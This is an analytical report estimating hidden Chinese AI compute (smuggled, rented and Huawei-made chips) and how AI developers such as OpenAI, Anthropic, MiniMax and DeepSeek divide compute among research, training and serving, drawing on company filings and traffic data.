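Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions, which narrows the interval. The combined interval starts at 290,000, above the lower end of either method's interval. This narrowing would be justified if the two methods' errors were independent, but both methods rely on press investigations and may count some of the same chips. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true figure exceeds 300,000, although the range from its first method includes 180,000.

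Other estimates are similar but not very independent. ChinaTalk's median is 452,000 H100e. It builds on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whose assumptions Epoch AI also borrowed. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, when a single prosecution, the Supermicro case, became public.

In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $18,000–25,000 per H100e, roughly the prices in the smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 130,000–180,000 H100e. This estimate assumes the entire difference was AI servers, but trade records often disagree for innocent reasons such as classification. A seizure in June shows how smuggling could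 produce such a gap. Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 AI servers that the shipper had declared as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

The Malaysian trade may include chips from cases that Epoch AI had already counted, so it can't simply be added to the 660,000, but it does make a very low total less likely. A September study by C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, does too. C4ADS examined six months of government records, counted only chips that documents explicitly mention, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

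The top of the range may also be too high. Smuggled chips appear in Nvidia's accounts as sales to someone else, and Epoch AI thinks most went through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. Subtracting the American companies in the table and China's legal purchases and production leaves about 3.3 million H100e for everyone else in the world. Smuggled chips would make up a fifth of that if they totaled 660,000 H100e, and almost half if they totaled 1.6 million. The higher figure would leave surprisingly little for European companies, governments' national AI projects and dozens of smaller cloud firms.

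### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can legally rent advanced American chips that they aren't allowed to buy, as long as the chips stay outside China. The customer's identity is usually private, and when ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, none would say.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million H100e (600,000 to 1.8 million), more than it attributes to any other source. It adds up plausible sizes for known projects, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals, and that multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate for smuggling.

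King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a far wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure adds up reported deals. The upper limit is all the compute that anyone could rent commercially. It starts with all AI chips sold since 2022 and subtracts those that belong to China or to companies without a cloud business, those that American AI labs use, and others that aren't for rent. Chinese companies could use 9 million only if they were the sole customers, and King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000. Even the lower figure isn't a strict minimum, because some reported deals may cover capacity that isn't running yet.

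ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and distant sites. That isn't convincing, because the heavy communication in training is between chips in the same data centre, and the developer only has to send in the data and take out the model. Fortune (2025) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build models there on Nvidia chips and bring them home. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article suggests that Chinese rules on exporting user data are the bigger obstacle.

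### Huawei's output and its memory supply

Huawei makes most of China's domestically produced AI chips, and its output depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it can't easily buy. HBM is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

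Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e. It builds this up from each source of memory:

| Memory source | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

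About two fifths of Huawei's 2026 output, measured in H100e, therefore depends on foreign memory that is running out or was obtained illegally. Anyone who tracks only finished chips would count this output as domestic and miss the smuggling.

Nvidia's output for the same year is about 23 million H100e, 26 times Huawei's. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China supplied that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

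The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures come close to that only if Huawei's sole source of memory is Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which makes the 2026 gap almost 200-fold. If Huawei's other sources of memory are included, a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 output. Both estimates support the conclusion that Huawei can't catch up soon, since nothing suggests it can grow 26-fold.

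Huawei's chips also need more power for the same amount of computation, so electricity use is a poor basis for comparing the two countries' compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI's fleet had about 920 per megawatt at the end of 2025. An analyst who applied OpenAI's ratio to Horinger would estimate nearly twice its actual capacity.

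### How the ratio changes

The next table starts with legal Chinese ownership at the end of 2025 and adds the missing parts one at a time. The American figure is the 15.6 million H100e that the large American companies own. Smuggling doesn't reduce it, because the smuggled chips mostly passed through other firms. Chips rented to Chinese companies reduce the amount that American companies can use if they belong to American clouds, and the last row assumes that they all do.

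| What counts as Chinese | China, million H100e | US ÷ China | Ratio across the hidden flows' ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's official sales and Huawei's chips | 1.11 | 14 | – |
| Plus smaller Chinese chip designers | 1.31 | 12 | – |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.97 | 7.9 | 5.4–9.8 |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 3.00 | 4.9 | 2.9–6.8 |

If none of the rented chips belonged to American companies, the final ratio would be 5.2. The bounds in the last row come from setting both flows to their low ends or both to their high ends, so the range is wider than a 90% interval. A few chips could also be counted twice, for instance if some of Megaspeed's missing chips never reached China and are rented to Chinese customers elsewhere.

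Published ratios for the US lead may differ only because people count different things. AI Frontiers gives 9 to 12 times, which is close to the ratio for chip ownership with little or no smuggling. Dan Wang's figure of roughly seven fits the ratio for chips located in each country. The customs-based shares, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, also give a ratio of about seven. These shares cover a slightly different period, but reassuringly, China's legal and smuggled chips together also come to about 10% of the world total.

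An official Chinese figure is lower. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP). That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit. The 16-bit figure is between the totals with and without smuggled chips, though it's unclear whether officials would count smuggled chips.

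ChinaTalk also commissioned a separate estimate based on demand. Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also reached about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging but should carry limited weight. In the companion article for ChinaTalk, Corvino has to guess at uses that leave almost no public trace, such as 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial AI. The supply count also includes chips that are broken or not yet installed, so an accurate estimate of the chips in use should be lower.

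### Which chips can run rollouts and serve customers

The hidden chips are better suited to RL and serving than to very large pretraining runs. Smuggled chips often arrive in small lots (sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300), and Nvidia won't service large clusters of them. Both make it harder to connect tens of thousands of chips for one pretraining run, but they matter less for rollouts or customer requests, which a developer can spread over many small sites.

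Rented capacity is more flexible, since it includes large, modern clusters. A Chinese developer could generate rollouts in Malaysia and send only the finished text back to China to update the model. It could also serve foreign customers from Malaysia, although data rules may prevent it from serving users in China from there. None of this work would show up in a count of Chinese-owned chips.

Huawei's chips also seem better suited to inference than to training. One version of its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950PR, is designed for reading a customer's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the reply. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. China's 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which count as about 225,000 H100e, could generate text as fast as 1.8 million H100s when memory bandwidth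 is the limit.

So the American lead in compute for RL and serving is probably smaller than the 12- to 14-fold lead in ownership suggests, and it may be less than 4.9-fold.

### Does hidden supply close the gap?

Smuggled and rented chips raise the compute available to Chinese companies from 1.3 to 3.0 million H100e. At the median estimate, the smuggled chips alone match xAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, which xAI was using to train frontier models. If one Chinese company controlled a large part of the hidden supply, it could have as much compute as a leading American lab.

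But China's compute is divided among many companies, and 3.0 million H100e is only about what OpenAI and Anthropic used together. Epoch AI argues that smuggling is unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the American cloud companies. The table supports this, since the United States has almost three times as much compute as China even with both hidden flows at the top of their ranges. The hidden supply greatly reduces the American lead but does not come close to eliminating it. It could matter more in comparisons of individual labs, and outsiders have little idea which Chinese labs have it.

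New production favours the United States. The five large American companies own about 60% of Nvidia's chips. If they buy the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output, they will add about 14 million H100e, 16 times what Huawei makes. That doesn't count the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Legal exports could change this faster than smuggling could. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in one year. Each counts as one H100e, so the sale would equal all the compute Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025, including smuggled and rented chips.

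## How companies divide compute between research, training and serving

If two developers have equal fleets, and one uses 30% of its compute to serve customers while the other uses 60%, the first has 1.75 times as much left for research. Counting chips or megawatts would not reveal this difference. Company accounts sometimes reveal it, because accountants separate the cost of serving customers (part of "cost of revenue") from research and development (R&D). An outsider can then estimate the cost of the final training runs and subtract it from the R&D compute bill. The company spent the remainder on experiments, synthetic data and models it never released.

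Few developers publish such detailed accounts. Most of the evidence comes from leaks about OpenAI and from the prospectuses companies must publish before selling shares to the public.

### Final training runs as a share of research

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed how much they had spent on compute for R&D. They also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of their final training runs and compare the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. They converted FLOP into dollars like this:

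> cost of a run = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed the chip was Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower memory and connections. They assumed a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. At $2 an hour and 25% utilisation, a pretraining run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million. The same amount of RL costs $5.6 million at 10% utilisation, and about $19 million at 3%, which is near the middle of the lower RL range in the article's appendix.

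| Company | R&D compute spending | Spending period | Share on final training runs | Implied cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 – September 2025 | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 – June 2025 | 12.3% | $27 million |

All three companies spent several times as much on other research as on the models they released. The individual percentages are rough. Going from the cheapest assumptions for pretraining (35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour) to the most expensive (15% and $3) raises the cost of a run 4.7-fold. To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations, each applying a single price and a single pretraining utilisation to every model. This was sensible because if they had drawn new values for each model, high and low guesses would have partly cancelled,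 making the final range too narrow.

The time windows matter too, because a company pays to train a model months before releasing it. Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, so they compared MiniMax's spending up to September 2025 with its models from calendar year 2025. If MiniMax's spending tripled every year, it would rise about 32% each quarter, and matching the 2025 models with 2025 spending would have lowered its share from 22.6% to about 17%.

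MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax didn't publish enough to determine the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimated its cost at $18 million (median), with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. The median is 40–56% of what MiniMax spent on final training runs, depending on which of the study's figures one uses. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4–23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's training runs but leaves its experiments in the R&D total.

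Z.ai's R&D figure covers only fees paid to outside compute providers. The company also owns and leases some equipment, so its total research compute was larger, and final training runs may have used less than 12.3% of it.

All of these are shares of spending, and final training runs' share of FLOP would probably be higher. Experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or wait for the next run, whereas engineers work hard to keep the chips busy during a final training run. If final runs achieved twice the utilisation of other research, a 9.6% share of spending would be about 17.5% of the FLOP, and a 22.6% share would be about 37%. RL reduces this difference because it lowers the average utilisation of final runs.

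Denain and Wu also considered whether companies that are behind spend less on experiments. A follower can read published papers, train on the output of better models, or simply know that something is possible, so it might put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this idea. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, which would be one cheap way to catch up. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's if Hailuo is excluded. Data from three companies can't settle the question, especially when MiniMax's share depends on a guess about a video model. If followers do need fewer experiments, an outsider who applied OpenAI's share to a Chinese lab would overestimate the lab's total research compute.

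### OpenAI and Google

The leaked figures for OpenAI also give a split between research and serving. In 2024 it spent $1.8 billion on inference and about $5 billion on training and research, so serving was a little over a quarter of the total of almost $7 billion. For 2025, its reported cloud bill was $16.3 billion and its projected spending on research compute was about $9 billion, which leaves $7.3 billion, or 45%, for serving. Because this estimate subtracts a projection from a reported total, the serving share should be stated no more precisely than "about half".

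On these figures, OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.4-fold in 2025, but its research spending grew only 1.8-fold and its serving costs roughly fourfold, so judging research growth by the total would have overestimated it. Estimates of research spending in 2026 also depend on the split. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute that year. Research would get $37 billion of that with the 2024 split and $28 billion with the 2025 split, or less if serving's share has kept growing.

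Google's accounts are harder to use because Google DeepMind is a small part of a very large company. The closest figure to research spending is the $16.8 billion that Alphabet reported for 2025 under "Alphabet-level activities", which includes the development of Google's general AI models as well as staff and various corporate costs. The cost of running those models for customers mostly falls under other headings, so the figure is a rough measure of research without serving, which is more than most companies provide. It doesn't show how much of the research budget went on compute.

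If half of that line in Alphabet's accounts went to compute, DeepMind's research compute cost $8.4 billion, close to OpenAI's $9 billion. But the two companies get different amounts of compute for a dollar. OpenAI rents chips at prices that include the cloud company's profit, while Google mostly uses chips it designed itself and spreads their cost over several years in its accounts. If an H100e-hour cost Google $1.00 and OpenAI $1.70, Google's $8.4 billion would buy about 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI's $9 billion. Both the $1.00 and the one-half share are only illustrations. If a third of the line went to compute, the two companies would have about the same amount at those prices. Alphabet's accounts are consistent with DeepMind having at least as much research compute as OpenAI, but they aren't enough to establish it.

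### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gave outsiders their first official accounts for a leading American AI developer. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's main cost line, "compute and infrastructure", was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. The table's values for other quarters come from figures collected in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile on an investment research site, and from a ratio for late 2025 in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Some of these values are calculated by subtraction.

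| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | $0.67–0.69 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Sacra points out that the compute line covers more than serving, so the last column is not a profit margin on serving customers. A developer could raise this ratio by cutting its research, without making serving any cheaper.

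Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, lists Anthropic's main expenses for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Other operating expenses were about $1.7 billion. The compute and infrastructure figure combines training and serving, and none of the figures shows how the chips were used.

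A press account, Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving tokens to customers in the same six months at $2.4 billion and the cost of computing and infrastructure for R&D at $9.7 billion. These can't both be compute costs, because they add up to $12.1 billion and Anthropic's total compute expense was only $8.95 billion. The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's entire R&D expense, including researchers' pay.

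On that reading, the figures still limit how much of the compute could have gone to research. Even if all personnel costs and all of the $1.7 billion belonged to R&D, at least $4.8 billion of the R&D expense must have been compute, which is 54% of the compute line. At the other extreme, if all of the $2.4 billion was spent on chips, R&D compute can't have exceeded $6.5 billion, or 73%. Research would therefore have taken 54% to 73% of Anthropic's compute spending, and everything else 27% to 46%. These limits hold only if Kahn's figures are right and the sales line includes no research costs.

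There is some reason to doubt the low end of the range for serving. According to Kahn, the $2.4 billion was 135% more than a year earlier, while revenue was 14 times as high. Each dollar spent on serving would then have brought in about six times as much revenue as the year before. Better software and busier chips could explain some of that, but a sixfold rise is large for one year. Part of the serving cost may be recorded elsewhere in the accounts. For example, a company might count the cost of serving free users as marketing.

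Spending can also mislead when the price of compute changes, as the November amendment shows. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter compute bill was for capacity rented at short notice, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Compute spending rose 77% from the second quarter to the third. Assuming Anthropic had no short-term capacity in the second quarter, the amount of compute it bought rose by only about a third if that capacity cost twice as much as multi-year capacity, and by about 18% if it cost three times as much.

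The $5.0 billion figure also narrows the estimate of Anthropic's capacity in that quarter. The total bill alone is consistent with 1.0 to 3.0 million H100e, depending on the price. If the short-term half of the bill was for compute at $4.50 an hour and the rest was for compute at $1.50, capacity was about 2.0 million H100e.

### What the prospectus leaves out

Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, criticise Anthropic's filing for not disclosing how much the company pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or how much it earns through each. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces, and all three also sell it computing power and have invested in it. Strauss and O'Reilly also criticise the filing for leaving out how many tokens Anthropic's models processed for customers, the revenue and cost per token, and how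 much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use.

They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for this information, and they compare it with the volumes, average prices and average production costs that oil and gas producers already have to report. Similar reporting would help outsiders estimate compute. Multiplying token volumes by the cost per token would give an independent figure for serving, and subtracting that from the total would leave research. The capacity figures would show how much of the spending went to chips already running.

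Strauss and O'Reilly also say that Anthropic's future accounts will be harder to compare with its past ones because the company is changing how it obtains computing. It has mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and it accounts for that equipment more like an investment, spreading the cost over time. Two developers with identical chips could therefore report different compute expenses in the same year if one rents a service and the other leases machines.

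Spending commitments are a better guide to the growth of a company's total compute than to how it will use its chips. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. That is 1.8 times the third-quarter rate of compute spending. Nearly all of it relates to compute and infrastructure, but the figure doesn't show how much will go to serving customers.

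### How good was the outside estimate?

Before the prospectus, the best public figure for Anthropic's 2025 compute spending was $6.8 billion, based on press reports. We can now check that estimate against the prospectus. Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year. Its fourth-quarter revenue was $2.04 billion, and Tully gives the ratio of revenue to compute as both 0.67 and 0.69, which implies that it spent another $2.96–3.04 billion on compute in that quarter. The 2025 total is therefore about $7.3–7.4 billion, so the earlier estimate was 7–8% too low.

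That is a good result for an estimate that relied on leaks. The revenue projection that Epoch AI took from The Information for its breakdown of Anthropic's costs was even closer, at $4.5 billion against an actual $4.59 billion. The compute figures may differ partly because "compute and infrastructure" includes items that a cloud bill doesn't. This is one company in one year, and the press reports drew on the company's own numbers, so estimates built from power data or satellite images may not be as accurate.

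The press total was only slightly wrong for the year, but the year-end spending rate it implied was further off. It implied that Anthropic was spending $10.8 billion a year at the end of December, while the quarterly accounts imply nearly $13 billion. At the price OpenAI seemed to be paying, the higher rate would buy about 860,000 H100e instead of 720,000, which brings the total just inside Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's capacity. This partly resolves the conflict between Anthropic's spending and its reported power. To have 1.19 million H100e, Epoch AI's central estimate, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.23 per H100e-hour, which is low but believable for a company that uses many Amazon and Google chips.

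Outsiders can also estimate growth rates well. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending in 2023 at $433 million and finds that OpenAI's has been growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's spending reached about $7.4 billion in 2025, so it grew 4.1-fold a year. Outsiders can now follow Anthropic's total compute spending closely, but they know far less about how much of it paid for research, and the accounts contain no figure for RL.

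### Work that fits more than one category

Better accounts would not remove every ambiguity, because some work belongs to more than one category.

Denain and Wu count the generation of synthetic data as research outside the final training run. One could equally assign it to the model that learns from the data, since that model would be worse without it. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 6 × 10²³ FLOP to write 3 trillion tokens. Counting this would add 17% to the pretraining compute of a new model with 40 billion active parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens. If the developer uses the same data for three models, it could assign the full amount to each, a third to each, or everything to the first.

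A company can also get training data from another company's model. If MiniMax did collect 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic would have counted the compute that generated them as serving customers, and MiniMax would have gained training data without using its own compute to generate it. At 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, far fewer than a pretraining run uses, so the error in counting FLOP would be small even if the data was valuable.

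When a researcher asks the company's own model to write code and run experiments, the chips do the same work as they would for a paying customer, and they may be the same chips. This is research compute if classified by purpose, but an outsider who estimated serving from the number of chips that run a developer's public models would count it as serving. For example, if 100,000 chips run those models and staff account for 15% of the work, the outsider would count 15,000 chips as serving when they are doing research or other internal jobs. Accountants can separate staff use from customer use if the company records who sent each request, but they still need a rule for classifying other internal work, such as an engineer using the model to repair the billing system.

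**Learning from customers.** A company that sells a coding assistant can record whether users accept its suggestions and use that data to update the model. Each suggestion is then also an RL rollout. Most accountants would presumably charge the cost of generating it to serving, because the company had to produce it anyway, and charge only the update to R&D. Generation can take most of the chip time in RL, as it did for the Cantonese models, so a company that trained this way could do a lot of RL and report very little spending on it.

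Serving needs more chips during the day than at night, and systems such as ROSE let developers use the spare chips for RL rollouts. Suppose 1,000 chips all serve customers for twelve hours, then 300 keep serving and 700 generate rollouts for the next twelve. Serving then accounts for 65% of chip-hours and RL for 35%. But a company could argue that it rented all 1,000 chips to meet daytime demand and that the night-time work was free, and so report that serving took 100%. Both methods are defensible, and outsiders usually don't know which one a company uses.

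Anthropic has at least part of what this kind of sharing requires. Forlini describes software, which Anthropic took years to build, that assigns workloads to chips across several cloud providers, including chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Outsiders therefore shouldn't assume that a data centre is permanently dedicated to one use, although the software doesn't prove that training and serving take turns on the same chips.

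### What developers must report by law

Regulators have also had to define training compute, because several laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of it. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must count all compute used before release to improve the model's capabilities, and the Act's examples are pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines follow the same approach, so RL counts too. This total covers more than Denain and Wu's final training run, which leaves out synthetic data, and much more than the estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token.

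Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's obligations for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. This used to be a high threshold for post-training. If Cursor's post-training for Composer 1.5 really used more compute than the base model's pretraining, it was well above the threshold.

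California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, but the definition doesn't mention synthetic data. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The amount of RL could determine whether a model is covered. With 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, GPT-5 would be far below the threshold if RL added 10%, and just over it if RL added 200%.

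Very little of this information reaches the public. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold, and must keep documentation that includes the compute used in training. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation but must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documents, which don't have to include training compute. California requires developers to publish information about each new frontier model, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework, but neither document has to give a FLOP figure. Outsiders can infer from them, at most, that the developer considers the model to be above 10²⁶ FLOP.

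These rules also apply to individual models, whereas accounts cover whole companies. A developer's total for one model leaves out failed experiments, unreleased models and customers' requests, and the developer doesn't have to report how much of the total was RL. A regulator with the totals for all of a developer's models could divide their sum by the company's R&D compute to calculate the share that Denain and Wu had to estimate. If a model's parameter count and number of training tokens are published, the regulator could also estimate its pretraining compute and subtract that from the total, which would leave roughly the compute used for RL and synthetic data together.

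## Token prices and token volumes as evidence of serving compute

Developers' accounts rarely separate serving from research, but what they sell is partly public. They charge for access to their models by the token, and output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices per million tokens as $2 for input and $10 for output with Sonnet 5.5, $4 and $20 with Opus 5.5, and $10 and $50 with Fable 5.1. Customers pay less for cached input, which the provider has recently processed and stored, and for batches of work that can wait.

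A token count is therefore a poor guide to what a customer paid. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens to search biological datasets. At list prices, those tokens would cost $420 if they were all Sonnet input and $10,500 if they were all Fable output.

### Two formulas

If an outsider knows how many tokens a model processed, the formula for serving compute is like the one for training, but with 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 6 because there is no backward pass:

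> chip-seconds = tokens × 2 × active parameters ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Estimating serving compute from token volumes requires the number of tokens the model processed, excluding cached input, the model's active parameter count, which closed developers don't publish, and the utilisation the chips achieved. Like the six-FLOP rule, this method underestimates the work done on long texts. *2025 Year-End Summary*, a review of inference software, describes the computation that relates tokens to one another as the main target for optimisation now that models can read more than a million tokens at once.

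An outsider who knows revenue instead can work from money:

> chip-hours = serving revenue × (1 − gross margin) ÷ cost of a chip-hour

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of the service. Estimating serving compute from revenue and gross margin assumes that those direct costs are nearly all compute, that the margin applies to all the revenue, and that the company counts all serving costs as direct costs. The method's main advantage for closed models is that it doesn't require knowing the model's size or utilisation.

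### DeepSeek's day of traffic

DeepSeek has published enough data to test the volume formula. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025, title translated) reports that the company's website, app and API (the interface that other companies' software uses) handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. Of the input tokens, 342 billion (56.3%) came from the cache. Serving used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips.

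The models therefore processed 266 billion new input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. V3 and R1 both have 37 billion active parameters, so at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, this took about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek does most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and at peak 8-bit speed 1,814 chips could have done 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in a day. This puts utilisation at about 10.4%, but the true figure is somewhat higher because the 2-FLOP rule leaves out part of the work.

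The same calculation for V3's training, using the 2.788 million chip-hours in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, gives 16.5%. The table shows how many chips an outsider would have estimated from the day's traffic under various assumptions.

| Tokens counted | Assumed share of 8-bit peak | Estimated chips | Error against 1,814 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input and output | 16.5%, as in V3's training | 1,140 | 37% too low |
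| New input and output | 20%, equal to 40% of 16-bit peak | 940 | 48% too low |
| All input and output | 16.5% | 2,030 | 12% too high |
| Output only | 16.5% | 440 | 76% too low |

The best estimate in the table contains two errors that mostly cancel by luck. Counting cached tokens as if the model had processed them raises the estimate by almost 80%, and assuming training-like utilisation lowers it by more than a third. The cancellation would fail for a service with a different share of cached tokens.

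Training-like utilisation is a reasonable guess for reading but a poor one for writing. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives DeepSeek's speeds per chip as 4,026 new input tokens a second (9,213 with cached ones) and 1,850 output tokens a second. Those work out to 15% and 7% of peak. At those speeds, the day's traffic needed 764 chips for reading and 1,051 for writing, and the sum of 1,815 agrees almost exactly with DeepSeek's own count. (The translated overview gives speeds eight times as high "for each H800", but they are really speeds for an eight-chip server.)

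Generating output thus occupied 58% of the chips while accounting for 39% of the arithmetic. The error from using a single utilisation figure depends on the ratio of input to output tokens. DeepSeek's customers sent 3.6 input tokens for every output token they received. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a production workload in which requests averaged 13,000 input tokens and 2,100 output tokens, a ratio of about six.

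Serving compute also varies with the time of day. DeepSeek ran its models on 278 servers at peak, 23% more than the average, and moved some of them to research and training at night. An outsider who counted the chips at the busiest hour would have attributed too much compute to serving.

### The same day in dollars

At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's serving cost $87,072 for the day. If every token had sold at R1's list prices ($0.14 per million for cached input, $0.55 for new input and $2.19 for output), revenue would have been $562,027. DeepSeek describes this as a profit of 545% relative to cost, which is equivalent to a gross margin of 84.5%.

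Actual revenue was much lower. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the same reasons DeepSeek gave: V3 cost less than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got discounts at night. If DeepSeek collected about a quarter of the list value, its margin was 40%. If it collected less than 15.5%, it lost money on serving.

An outsider who multiplied the tokens by list prices and assumed a 40% margin would have estimated about 7,000 chips, almost four times the real number. The formula works, but it requires a company's actual revenue and the margin on it, which a price list doesn't include.

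### Anthropic's revenue in 2025

The price formula is more useful for Anthropic because outsiders know its revenue but not its model sizes. Epoch AI uses figures of $4.5 billion for Anthropic's 2025 revenue and $6.8 billion for its cloud compute spending, and considers gross margins between 40% and 80%. At a 40% margin, serving would have cost $2.7 billion, or 40% of compute spending. At an 80% margin, it would have cost $0.9 billion, or 13%.

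The prospectus figures change this estimate only slightly. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) puts revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, and Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* puts compute and infrastructure spending at $7.33 billion. With the same margins, serving customers accounts for 13% to 38% of that spending. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that share would pay for an average of 70,000 to 210,000 H100e during the year.

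The range is wide because the formula uses the share of revenue left after the margin. Doubling the margin from 40% to 80% cuts that share by two-thirds, from 60% to 20%. Errors in the margin also matter more when it is high. Overestimating it by five percentage points lowers the estimated cost by 8% if the true margin is 40%, and by 25% if it is 80%.

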